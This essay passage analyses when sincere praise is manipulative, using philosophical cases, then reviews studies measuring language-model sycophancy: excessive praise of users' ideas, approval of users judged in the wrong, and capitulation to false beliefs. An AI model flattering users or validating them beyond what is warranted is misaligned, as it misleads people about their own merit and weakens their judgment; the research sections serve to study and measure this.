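Gorin also describes a flatterer whose praise is sincere. Carlos, who recently got a bad performance review from his boss, Lucinda, tells her at the company holiday party that her restructuring of the distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if he had thought her incompetent. Carlos is the sort of speaker Eylon and Heyd have in mind.

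Yet Lucinda doesn't need any information from Carlos. She already thinks her restructuring was brilliant, many other people have told her so, and Carlos assumes she won't give much weight to his opinion because he has so little business experience. Gorin still considers him a manipulator because he deceives her about his purpose, though about nothing else. He wants Lucinda to think her work prompted the compliment, and his plan would probably fail if she knew he was only trying to get into her good graces.

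Gorin suggests that conversation is subject to a "Transparency Norm", under which people should not hide their intentions from someone if those intentions are relevant to that person's own intentions or interests. He says the norm may apply more in some settings than in others. It probably has to, because people often keep harmless purposes to themselves. For example, a host may invite the neighbours to dinner partly because he hopes to borrow their ladder, and few neighbours would think he should have told them.

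One way to judge whether hiding a motive matters is to imagine revealing it. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. In a simple version for case B, Dana tells Omar the talk was good and adds that she is saying so because she is about to ask for money and wants him in a good mood. If Omar would then have no complaint, his objection was to the secrecy, but if he would still have one, something else was wrong as well.

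Whether people would object to a hidden motive behind praise is a different question from whether the praise would still work if they knew about it. Someone planning a surprise party has to lie to her friend about where she is taking him for dinner, because the truth would ruin the plan, but he is unlikely to object to the secrecy once he finds out.

Disclosure removes the problem of a hidden motive, and in case B Dana has already disclosed most of hers by making her request straight after the compliment. The only thing Omar doesn't know is that she would otherwise have said nothing, and he may well guess that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two theories that would treat this remaining secret differently. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, so it matters whether Dana is trying to look as if she came over to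 discuss the talk. Gregory Whitfield holds that a manipulator's methods need only make her intentions obscure and deniable. Praise does this well, because Dana could always say that she had been meaning to compliment him anyway.

As the Encyclopedia points out, nagging and peer pressure are difficulties for both theories, because everyone can see what the nagger wants. In a counterexample from Gorin, a man who wants a colleague's promotion tries to make her, a recovering alcoholic, start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes how pleasant it is to be drunk, all without hiding his aim. She eventually relapses and loses the promotion. Gorin concludes that manipulation doesn't require deception. So a hidden motive may explain what is wrong with Carlos's compliment, but being open would not be enough to clear Dana of manipulation.

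Dana may also have a respectable reason to keep quiet about her motive. If she admits that she wants something, Omar can't tell whether she is an honest judge or a flatterer. Suppose he thinks the two are equally likely and that each would praise talks at the rates given earlier. After her compliment, he should put the chance that his talk was good at about 43%, compared with 77% if he knew she was honest. Mentioning her motive would help him understand why she spoke, but it would probably make his estimate of the talk less accurate. That doesn't entitle her to mislead him about the motive, but someone who keeps quiet about it isn't necessarily trying to hide a fraud.

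Wittig's practical way around this is to ask the person giving the praise, "Why do you say that?" He argues that praise can be more truthful than flattery and just as open to manipulative use. If a man tells his beautiful date that she is beautiful, it may be straightforward praise, but a clever date might suspect another purpose. Asking whether he means it won't help her, since he does. If Omar asks Dana why she praised him in case B, she can say that the talk was good and that she also has a favour to ask, while Carlos would have to invent a reason. But a flatterer who is prepared to praise bad work is probably also prepared to lie about why he is doing it.

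### Timing and obligation

Dana could have praised the talk as Omar left the stage, but she waited until she needed his signature. Her timing looks suspicious, though people wait for a good time to make most requests. A sensible employee doesn't ask for money while her boss is reading about a lost contract. Waiting for Omar to be in a good mood seems innocent, and Dana goes only one step further by using praise to improve his mood.

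Praising Omar earlier wouldn't necessarily be better. If she complimented the talk a month before asking for the money, he would probably find it easier to refuse, but he would also be less likely to connect the two. In another of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure you believe it, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising other people who lie. Everything he tells you in that time is true, and you are right to believe it. Gorin thinks that if you later read about the plan in the man's journal, you could reasonably say he had been manipulating you the whole time.

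Yet good friends also use praise to make later criticism easier to accept. The Greek essayist Plutarch, writing in about AD 100, says that well-timed praise suits friendship as much as criticism does. He says that people whom a friend has praised willingly can later accept his criticism without distress, because they believe that a man who is glad to praise "blames only when he must". Like the liar in Gorin's example, a friend who gives such praise is building trust, and may know it. But he has earned that trust, and he uses it to tell the other person something true.

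Whether the praise is manipulative, then, depends on what it is preparing for. If Dana spends two months accurately praising Omar's work so that he won't look closely at a dishonest budget, her plan is much like the liar's. If the budget is honest and she only wants to be on good terms with him before raising it, she is closer to Plutarch's friend. The disclosure test gives the same result, because the friend could explain what he was doing without embarrassment and the liar couldn't. The friend's explanation might even make his criticism easier to take.

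It is harder to remove a sense of obligation by disclosing the motive. Omar may feel he owes Dana something for being pleasant to him, although the experiments on favours suggest that a sense of debt has less influence than people suppose. If she tells him that she hoped the compliment would help her get the money, he might feel released from any debt. He might just as easily feel it more strongly, because he now knows what she wants in return. An easy way to refuse, such as getting the request by email, would help him without revealing her motive.

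Being open about the motive for praise removes the secrecy but not necessarily the pressure. If a manager tells his staff that he is about to praise them so that they will find it hard to refuse overtime, he has been completely honest, but they may still find it hard to refuse.

### Approving the budget for the wrong reason

Perhaps the trouble is that Omar's talk has nothing to do with Dana's budget. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, holds that people who are manipulated either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. In his first example, someone exploits his insecurity to make him oppose anti-discrimination policies at the office. In his second, someone persuades him to support the policies, but only as a way to impress his boss.

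Both could happen in case B. If the budget is too high and Omar approves it because Dana has put him in a good mood, he has failed to do what he had reason to do. If the budget is sound and he approves it because of his mood, he has done the right thing for the wrong reason. In either case, Renzo would say that she got him to approve it by using his own ability to make decisions. He compares manipulation to the way Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting a fence so that his friends will decide to paint it for him.

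Renzo's second example may go too far, however. If supporting the policies really would impress his boss, the person who tells him so has given him accurate information about his own interests. Barnhill declined to call Karl Rove a manipulator for giving the president this kind of advice. People also do many good deeds for slightly wrong reasons. Someone who gives to a lifeboat charity because the collector has a nice smile has been influenced by something irrelevant, but it would be harsh to say the collector manipulated her by smiling.

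Renzo can answer part of this by pointing to intention, since he thinks a manipulator must lead the other person astray deliberately. It therefore matters what Dana wants the compliment to do. Suppose Omar is in a foul temper and has been rejecting requests all morning without reading them. Dana mentions the talk because she hopes it will cheer him up enough to look at her figures. If it works, he will judge the budget better than he would have otherwise. Gorin allows for such cases, since he thinks an emotion sometimes helps a person recognise the reasons he has and then works as part of his ability to reason, although the speaker may still be wrong to hide her intentions. But if Dana hopes Omar will be too pleased with himself to read the figures at all, she wants his pleasure to replace the reasons.

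Gorin's own theory is that manipulation is influence that "fails to track reasons". He contrasts it with honest persuasion. If someone who is arguing in good faith suddenly notices that her argument is unsound, she will normally stop, even if the listener hasn't noticed and is happily agreeing with her. A manipulator would carry on, because she cares only whether it is working. Gorin then distinguishes three kinds of manipulation, and Dana could be guilty of any of them:

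- She may know that Omar has no good reason to approve the budget, and praise him to get it approved anyway.
- She may think that he does have good reason to approve it, but not care about that, because all she wants is the money.
- She may want him to approve it because he has good reason to, and use praise because she expects him to ignore the reason. Gorin calls this paternalistic manipulation.

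On this account, case B is probably manipulation, because Dana chose her compliment for its effect and the quality of the talk is no reason to approve the budget. Klenk, who defines manipulation by the manipulator's lack of concern for reasons, would agree. But Gorin's theory also covers a lot of behaviour that people don't mind. A barrister may give a jury excellent arguments only because her client is paying her, and may be ready to use worse ones if they would be more persuasive. Most people wouldn't say that her excellent arguments manipulate the jury. One reason may be that jurors know a barrister's job is to argue for her client, so her motive is in effect disclosed before she speaks, and the other side has a barrister too.

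This suggests that disclosure helps keep Omar from deciding for the wrong reason, although it doesn't settle the matter. He could know exactly why Dana is complimenting him and still approve the budget because he is pleased. But he could also think, "She wants me in a good mood, so I had better read this carefully", and Dana would have made that easier. It is hard to accuse her of interfering with his decision if she has just told him what to watch out for.

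### Praise with a purpose that nobody minds

Even moralists who condemned flattery accepted some praise that had a purpose beyond honest appreciation. In *Of Flattery*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, Thomas Aquinas considers the objection that flattery can't be a sin because it is only praising people to please them. He replies that whether praise is wrong depends on the circumstances. A person who praises someone to console him, or to encourage him to make progress in something good, shows the virtue of friendship. So Aquinas has no objection to praise with a further purpose, provided that the purpose is the other person's good.

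Aquinas does object to praise for gain, however, and he makes no exception for true praise. He also objects to praising people for things that are bad or still uncertain, and quotes a biblical warning not to praise a man before he has spoken. Dana did wait until after the talk to give her praise. Aquinas would probably consider her fault a small one. He thinks flattery is a mortal sin only in serious cases, such as praising someone's sins or deceiving him to injure him. It is a venial, or lesser, sin if the flatterer wants only to please, to avoid some evil or to get something she needs.

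Eylon and Heyd find Aquinas too lenient because he pays little attention to what flattery does to friendship. But Aquinas isn't really asking whether praise like Dana's is manipulative. A person who praises colleagues only when she wants something is ungenerous, and that is a fault whether or not her praise affects Omar's decision. Some of the discomfort people feel about case B may be dislike of this fault. Miller (2009) observes in *Flattery and Praise* that people can praise excellence almost involuntarily, as when an audience bursts into applause. Omar might reasonably be disappointed that his talk didn't have that effect on Dana, but her lack of spontaneous praise isn't manipulation.

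People can use praise to influence someone without manipulating him, and encouragement is the clearest example. A piano teacher tells a boy that his left hand was much steadier this week, which is true, and she says it because she wants him to keep practising. The remark gives him a reason to practise, since it shows that practice is working. She could tell him why she said it, and he would probably be pleased. The same is true of a manager who praises a nervous employee's first report so that the employee will volunteer to write the next one.

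Good intentions are not enough to keep sincere praise from being manipulative. Suppose the teacher knows that the boy wants to give up the piano for football, and she praises his piano playing every time he mentions football. She sincerely thinks he will later be glad he kept playing. Gorin would call this paternalistic manipulation if she chose her praise only for its effect on the boy. Renzo, in a 2025 paper quoted in the Encyclopedia, argues that a paternalistic manipulator still imposes her own goal, even when that goal is the other person's happiness. A defender could say that the praise is accurate and that the boy ought to know he is talented before he decides. That would be a good defence if she also told him honestly what she thought of his football.

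Courtship is a harder case for Eylon and Heyd, because a suitor says flattering things to get something he wants very much. They reply that he isn't a flatterer, and that his exaggerations are honest in their context, because he believes his own words, at least figuratively, and seeks love between equals rather than personal benefit. This seems reasonable, but it weakens their case against Dana. If a suitor may praise someone in the hope of winning her love, hoping to get something through praise can't be enough to make a compliment counterfeit. The objection has to be that Dana wants money, or that her compliment has no real connection with what she wants. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose work the Encyclopedia discusses, instead accepts that people often manipulate each other when cultivating romantic love, and argues that this can be harmless and even valuable.

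Cohen would say something similar about case B, since he treats a great deal of manipulation as a harmless part of getting along with people. He could call Dana's compliment slightly manipulative without implying that she should have kept it to herself. This view is appealing because offices would be unpleasant if people had to examine their motives before saying anything nice, and an accurate compliment from someone who wants a favour is often better than none. Omar may also be able to enjoy the compliment and still reject the budget.

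But the example is less innocent than a cheerful greeting, because other people have an interest in the department's money. Eylon and Heyd point out that successful flatterers may get things they don't deserve, at the expense of third parties. If Omar can fund only one project and chooses Dana's because of her compliment, that is unfair to a colleague who submitted a better proposal without mentioning the talk, even if Dana was completely open with Omar. This gives managers a reason to distrust praise from people who want money, but it doesn't show that Dana manipulated Omar, since an honest bribe would be just as unfair.

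### Which cases manipulate

The cases in the table all involve sincere praise from someone who has something to gain or some other purpose.

| What the speaker does | Is it manipulation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos praises Lucinda's work, and would have praised it if it had been terrible | Yes | He needs her to believe that her work prompted the compliment, and it didn't |
| Dana praises Omar's delivery so that he won't think about his faulty figures | Yes | She uses a true remark to give him a false impression |
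| Dana gives Omar months of accurate praise so that he won't check a dishonest budget | Yes | She builds up trust in order to abuse it |
| Dana had already decided to compliment Omar, and does so when she sees him about the budget | No | The budget affects only when she says it |
| Dana praises the talk so that Omar will calm down and read her figures | No, if she would admit it | She is helping him to consider the reasons |
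| The piano teacher points out real progress so that the boy will practise | No | The praise gives him a relevant reason, and she could tell him why she said it |
| The teacher uses accurate praise to keep the boy away from football | Disputed | She means well and tells the truth, but she may be making his decision for him |
| Dana admits her motive, but asks for an answer on the spot | Disputed | Omar knows what she is doing and may still find it hard to refuse |
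| Dana praises the talk honestly, hoping that a pleased Omar will approve the budget | Disputed | Her praise is informative, but she wants it to influence a decision it has nothing to do with |

In the last row, which is the purest form of case B, Dana would never praise a bad talk. If manipulation requires a false belief about something important, she hasn't manipulated Omar, because he is wrong only about a detail of her motive. If wanting someone to act for an irrelevant reason is enough, she has at least tried to manipulate him. The second view seems more plausible when she hopes his good mood will take the place of reading the budget than when she expects him to read it anyway and only wants him to be friendly while he does.

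Dana herself may not know which of these she is hoping for. The Encyclopedia cites arguments by Marcia Baron and Kate Manne that people can manipulate others without knowing it, and a person who wants her budget approved has little reason to examine her motives closely. Omar can't examine her motives, but he can find out whether her compliments depend on the quality of the work.

Plutarch recommends checks of this kind in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend"). He advises people to notice whether someone praises them in their absence as well as to their faces, whether he praises everyone else who does the same thing, and whether he keeps changing his mind. Carlos would do badly on all of these if Lucinda lost her job and he had a new boss to please. The scrupulous Dana would do better, but not perfectly. She would tell anyone who asked that Omar's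 talk was good, and she wouldn't change her opinion when he moved to another department. But she wouldn't compliment a trainee who had given an equally good talk, because a trainee can't approve budgets. Omar could test her by asking what she thought of the trainee's talk, or of the very bad talk he gave last month.

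## How much do language models praise their users, and what does the praise do?

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it learns from enormous amounts of text how to reply to users. Researchers can test one much as Omar could test Dana. They can show it thousands of contributions of known quality, supposedly from children, engineers and professors, and see which ones it praises.

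Sycophancy is the usual term for a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise users more than is justified. Most of the research has been about agreement and validation, so it is less useful for understanding flattery than its titles suggest.

### Praise, agreement and validation

Suppose Omar pastes his talk arguing for a four-day week into a chatbot and adds that the audience's questions annoyed him. If the chatbot says a four-day week is a good idea, it is agreeing with him. If it says anyone would have been annoyed, it is validating his feelings. It praises him only if it evaluates him or his work favourably, for instance by calling the argument unusually perceptive.

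A chatbot could call a user's argument perceptive and then reject it, or accept it without commenting on its quality. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore treat praise as a separate problem from agreement. They count as praise only positive evaluations of a user's attributes, performances or products, which includes "That is a brilliant insight" but not "I understand why you feel that way". They also cite earlier work, partly their own, which found that agreement and praise depend on separable processes inside a model.

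Other classifications of sycophancy leave less room for praise. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, classify it by whether the model goes along with the user's factual claims, evaluations or feelings. But if Omar pastes in his talk without comment and a chatbot calls it superb, the chatbot isn't going along with anything he said. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. In their example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies, "You did what's right for you". The reply validates the user even though it contradicts him, but it doesn't mention his talents or work.

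Praise is the most direct way for a chatbot to give Omar a false belief about his own merit, while agreeing with him would mainly affect what he believes about the four-day week.

### Measuring excess

Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure, SyPr, compares the praise in a reply with the amount that the user's contribution warrants. Counting compliments would not be enough, because the same words can suit one person and patronise another. "Great job" is ordinary encouragement for a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but an odd thing to say to an engineer.

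To measure the observed praise, a second language model goes through the reply sentence by sentence, marking each piece of praise and rating its intensity from 0 to 1. "That's correct" gets one of the lowest scores, and "That's an exceptionally insightful observation" gets a much higher one. The model also records whether the praise is for the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). The intensities for each kind are added up, so several mild compliments can score as high as one extravagant one.

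Warranted praise depends on the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the user's expected ability, E, both between 0 and 1. For questions in school maths, economics and chemistry, V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For moral reasoning, it is the score on a grading rubric. E is the score a person like the user would probably get. Of the several ways the researchers tried to estimate E, a language model's guesses from the user's earlier conversation worked best, slightly ahead of the researchers' own figures.

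The difference between the two, Δ = V − E, shows how far the user did better than expected. The warranted amount, W, is then

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁Δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Warranted praise therefore grows as people exceed expectations, but it levels off, so no achievement deserves unlimited praise. β₀ sets how much praise someone deserves for doing exactly as well as expected, β₁ sets how quickly that amount rises, and α converts the result to the scale of the observed praise. The researchers estimated these values from human judgements of which replies went too far.

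The excess is the observed praise minus the warranted praise, or zero if the reply contains less praise than is warranted. The final score is the weighted sum of the excesses for person, process and outcome praise.

In an invented example, α is 1, β₀ is −2, β₁ is 4, and a reply contains 0.6 units of praise, all of one kind. An expert with an expected ability of 0.9 gets a routine question right, so Δ is 0.1. The warranted praise is σ(−1.6), or 0.17, and the excess is 0.43. If a child with an expected ability of 0.2 gives the same answer, Δ is 0.8, the warranted praise is σ(1.2), or 0.77, and there is no excess. The table adds a few more users who receive the same reply.

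| User | Expected ability | Answer | Δ | Warranted praise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | Right | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Average student | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Child | 0.2 | Right | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Expert | 0.9 | Wrong | −0.9 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Child | 0.2 | Wrong | −0.2 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The last row is debatable. A good teacher might praise a child who worked carefully through a problem and slipped at the end, but V records only that the answer was wrong, so nearly all of that praise would count as excess. This is less of a problem for moral reasoning, because the rubric gives partial credit.

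To test the measure, two of the researchers independently read 1,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and marked which ones contained excessive praise. They used some of these judgements to set the parameters and kept the rest for testing. Given a random excessive reply and a random acceptable one, SyPr scores the excessive one higher about 92% of the time. Counting praise without any context is right 85% of the time, and considering the quality of the contribution raises this only to 86%, so most of the improvement comes from also considering the user's ability. An earlier measure of social sycophancy reached 76%, and GPT-5.4 reached 70% when the researchers simply asked it to judge.

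The people who designed SyPr also supplied the judgements, which works in its favour. The researchers therefore asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, to judge replies using only a definition of praise. SyPr's success rate against the teachers' judgements was 84%, still well ahead of the alternatives. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the teachers agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at about 0.45. People evidently share some idea of excessive praise but often disagree about particular replies.

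### Where the excess is

The researchers applied SyPr to four models, using 13,200 combinations of user, contribution and prompt. Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, and 29.0% and 32.3% from two Chinese models, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash respectively.

These averages combine tasks with very different rates. On moral reasoning, the rate was 41.9% for Claude, 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. Claude's rate was only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. In one moral exercise, a user presented as a therapist suggested that "being there seems better than walking away". Claude called it a nuanced answer "that most people would not arrive at naturally". The researchers also tried statements that sound deep but mean very little. When a user presented as a teacher wrote, "The universe is the ground of a jumble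 of balance", Claude called it poetic and contemplative.

The researchers suggest that models overpraise more where the standards are less clear. Models don't seem especially sparing with praise on the factual questions, where GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% of contributions, whatever the user's ability. But the study made only half of the answers wrong, and "That's correct" counts as mild praise, so a model could get close to that figure just by telling people when they were right. When responding to moral reasoning, a model has no such easy way to be both pleasant and accurate.

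The human judgements confirm the general pattern. The two researchers found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning and in none of its replies on economics. Their figures for Claude were well below SyPr's on moral reasoning (29.6% against 41.9%) but well above it overall (18.6% against 12.0%). They read only a sample, so the figures needn't match exactly, and the contrast between tasks is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

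Models mostly praised what users had written and seldom told users they were clever. The most common theme was insight. Depending on the model, between 19.5% and 44.0% of replies praised the user's originality, nuance or depth, and nearly all of that praise was excessive. Praise for getting something done was excessive far less often. A user might therefore dismiss "You're a genius" as politeness but still come to believe that an ordinary idea was unusual.

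Half of the tests ended the user's contribution with "What do you think?", which raised the rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4, from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude, from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen and from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek. (The other three models' overall rates are the averages of these pairs, but GPT-5.4's pair averages about 11%, not its overall rate of 15.1%, so one of its figures may be wrong.) The researchers think the question may lead a model to assume that the user wants reassurance. If so, a model's praise is least reliable when the user is asking for an honest opinion.

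The researchers also sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but the average praise it gave stayed between 0.43 and 1.87. The other three models showed the same pattern. On moral questions and profound-sounding statements, users with high expected ability also received about as much praise as everyone else. People learn little about their work from praise that depends so little on what they deserve, whether it comes from a model or a flatterer.

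The 200-fold figure needs some caution, however. If a reply gives less praise than is warranted, its excess is zero, and raising the warranted amount further doesn't change the score. Human judgements about which replies went too far are therefore little help in deciding whether an outstanding contribution warrants 4 units of praise or 8. The bottom of the scale matters more, and there GPT-5.4 gave at least ten times as much praise as the exchanges warranted.

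Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. There is no neutral way to decide how much praise is too much, and a school for young children may reasonably want more than a law firm would. The users were invented and the exchanges were short, so the tests may overstate or understate how much praise someone gets after discussing a novel with a chatbot every evening for six months. The researchers also didn't measure how the praise affected anyone.

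### Demands for praise, and newer models

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026), an independent researcher, gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 prompts designed to bring out sycophancy and collected 8,830 replies. One of the seven categories of prompt explicitly demanded praise or validation of the user's intellect or abilities. Replies to these demands averaged 3.27 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastically sycophantic), the highest of any category. Replies to requests for help with something unethical averaged 1.72. The models were apparently much more willing to endorse users' inflated opinions of themselves than their unethical plans.

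A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and challenge false premises reduced the average for demands for praise to 1.28, even though it didn't mention praise. A longer instruction that made the model work through a series of checks before answering was less effective in seven of the eight versions. This suggests that the models could often identify the praise as undeserved, or at least unsupported, but gave it anyway unless instructed otherwise.

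The scores came from Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models under test. It doesn't seem to have been lenient, since an outside model, DeepSeek V3, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average. The human check was weak because the five raters included Keough and three family members. The prompts also measure something different from SyPr. Someone who demands a compliment has less reason to mistake it for an independent opinion than someone who simply hands over an essay. Because the scores combine praise with other kinds of validation, they don't show how much of each the models gave.

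Progress across versions was uneven. Over all the prompts and instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, while the 2.5 generation between them did worse. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6, the version in the SyPr tests, but a general improvement in sycophancy doesn't show how much of it was in praise.

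Anthropic qualifies the good news by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, a phrase normally used for people who spoil others' enthusiasm. Neither SyPr nor Keough's scale would detect that fault, because the best possible score on both goes to a model that never praises anyone, even a child who has just solved a hard problem.

### What praise from a machine does to people

Researchers studied flattery by computers long before language-model chatbots existed. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite an early experiment, *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), and a newer paper as evidence that praise from a machine affects people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere. Similarly, the department-store leaflet improved people's attitudes to the store although they knew the reason for the compliments. A common explanation is that people treat computers as social actors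 and respond to them out of habit as they would to a person.

In the newer paper, *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) compared praise and flattery from service robots and human staff. Across five studies, customers were more receptive to flattery from a robot but preferred praise from a human. The researchers' explanation is that customers thought a human who flattered them was selfish and a human who praised them was generous, but didn't think the robot had any motive.

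If that explanation is right, people's suspicion of flatterers may not protect them from flattering machines. Omar discounts Dana's compliment because he knows she wants her budget approved, but he might see no reason to discount a robot's. Making the robot look more human did not change what people assumed, but drawing attention to its thought processes did, and people then liked its praise better than its flattery. These studies are among the few that varied praise directly, but findings about a robot in a shop may not apply well to a chatbot that someone consults about an essay.

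In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to separate compliments from agreement. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot was warm and complimentary with some participants and neutral with others. Within each group, it adopted the opinions of some participants and kept presenting both sides to the rest.

The complimentary chatbot gave people a stronger sense of human contact than the neutral one (an average of 4.10 versus 3.56 on a seven-point scale). People who felt more contact also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. This fits the idea that praise works through warmth, but the researchers controlled which chatbot people used, not how much contact they felt, so the link between contact and these two outcomes is only a correlation.

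Agreement may flatter users more effectively without compliments. The complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it kept presenting both sides (4.03) than when it adopted the user's opinion (3.55), whereas the neutral chatbot seemed more authentic when it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). Seeming authentic was correlated with being trusted. One man compared the complimentary, agreeable version to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another man, whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone, thought it did so because he was making good points.

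The experiment does not isolate praise completely. The complimentary chatbot's instructions included the phrases "You're absolutely right!" and "I completely understand your perspective!", which express agreement and validation. The neutral version was also more formal. People rated the two chatbots as almost equally complimentary (4.97 for the complimentary one and 4.81 for the neutral one), so either the praise was faint or the neutral chatbot seemed quite pleasant too.

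### Approval of what people have done

The largest effects come from experiments that didn't vary praise. Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models approved of their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

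Endorsement made people feel more in the right than disapproval did, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the live chats. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Yet they trusted the endorsing chatbot 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more inclined to consult it again about similar questions. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

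Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone in one experiment, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. How far people felt in the right depended on whether the reply approved of them, and tone had no significant effect. Friendliness is different from a compliment, but the result is a reason not to assume that everything pleasant a chatbot says has the same effect.

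There was no neutral group because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the pleasure of approval and how much from the sting of disapproval. This matters a good deal for a comparison with flattery, because an employee who merely refrains from criticising the boss isn't flattering him.

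Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide the missing comparison, though on different tasks. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no such instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. In another, 198 people each got feedback on two emails they had written.

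People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary version. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, though with only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a small advantage. The results suggest that people marked the accuracy-first version down for its frank criticism rather than rewarding extra sycophancy. The ordinary model may also have been as agreeable as anyone wanted already. When a user repeatedly pressed it to accept wrong answers, it was right only 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

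The email study most closely resembles Omar asking a chatbot about his talk. People's final drafts were about equally good whichever version had advised them, at least according to another language model that graded the drafts without knowing which version was involved. The sycophantic instructions again called for agreement and validation, not praise specifically, so the study can't show how compliments alone would have affected people's ratings or their writing.

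Agreeing with users can also reduce their trust. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) tested false agreement rather than flattery. In a task with 100 participants, one group used a model that went along with users' beliefs even when they were factually wrong. That group relied on the model only 58% of the time and said afterwards that they trusted it less than before, while trust rose in the comparison group. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people could not easily check whether the chatbot was right about their quarrel, and a compliment on an essay is similarly hard to check.

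### Do users think better of themselves?

If flattery works by deceiving people, a chatbot's praise should change what they believe about their own merit. Cheng and colleagues measured a narrower belief, whether people thought they were in the right in a particular dispute. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs about merit directly by asking people how they compared with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot raised people's opinion of themselves.

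*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them, or one with no special instructions, while a fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. In the second, the topics were abortion, immigration and healthcare. In the third, the researchers separated chatbots that supplied facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

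The chatbots' one-sided facts made people's political opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone who thinks a chatbot is neutral has no reason to discount what it says about him, or what its agreement seems to imply.

People's opinion of their own intelligence rose after a conversation about gun control, even though the researchers varied the chatbot's support for political views, not its praise. A chatbot told to affirm someone's perspective may well have added some compliments. Or perhaps people decided for themselves that they were intelligent, as the man with the neutral chatbot decided that his arguments must be good. In that case, a chatbot could inflate someone's self-image without praising them.

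In a cleaner test, everyone would receive the same criticism of an essay they had written, and half would also receive a sentence of undeserved praise. Participants would then predict the mark an independent examiner would give. If the praised group predicted higher marks, the praise would have changed their beliefs about the essay. If they only liked the chatbot more, the praise would have worked through warmth. None of the language-model experiments described here used this design.

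The experiments also don't report whether users felt they owed the chatbot something. Sun and Wang suggest that people may reciprocate a chatbot's compliments, but they measured trust, not whether people felt indebted. One of their questions was whether people would feel a sense of personal loss if they could no longer use the chatbot, which sounds more like attachment than obligation. The chatbots also didn't follow the compliment with an awkward request, as Dana does, so nobody had to disappoint them. The evidence on machines is therefore almost entirely about belief and liking, and doesn't test the pressure account.

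Du and colleagues also point out that people often flatter each other where others can hear, such as in meetings and at parties, whereas a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader. Studies of onlookers found that they are often quicker to suspect flattery than the person who receives it. If Dana calls a poor talk superb in front of the whole department, somebody may catch Omar's eye, but usually nobody else is there when a chatbot says the same thing.

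## Can a language model's praise be manipulative if the model wants nothing?

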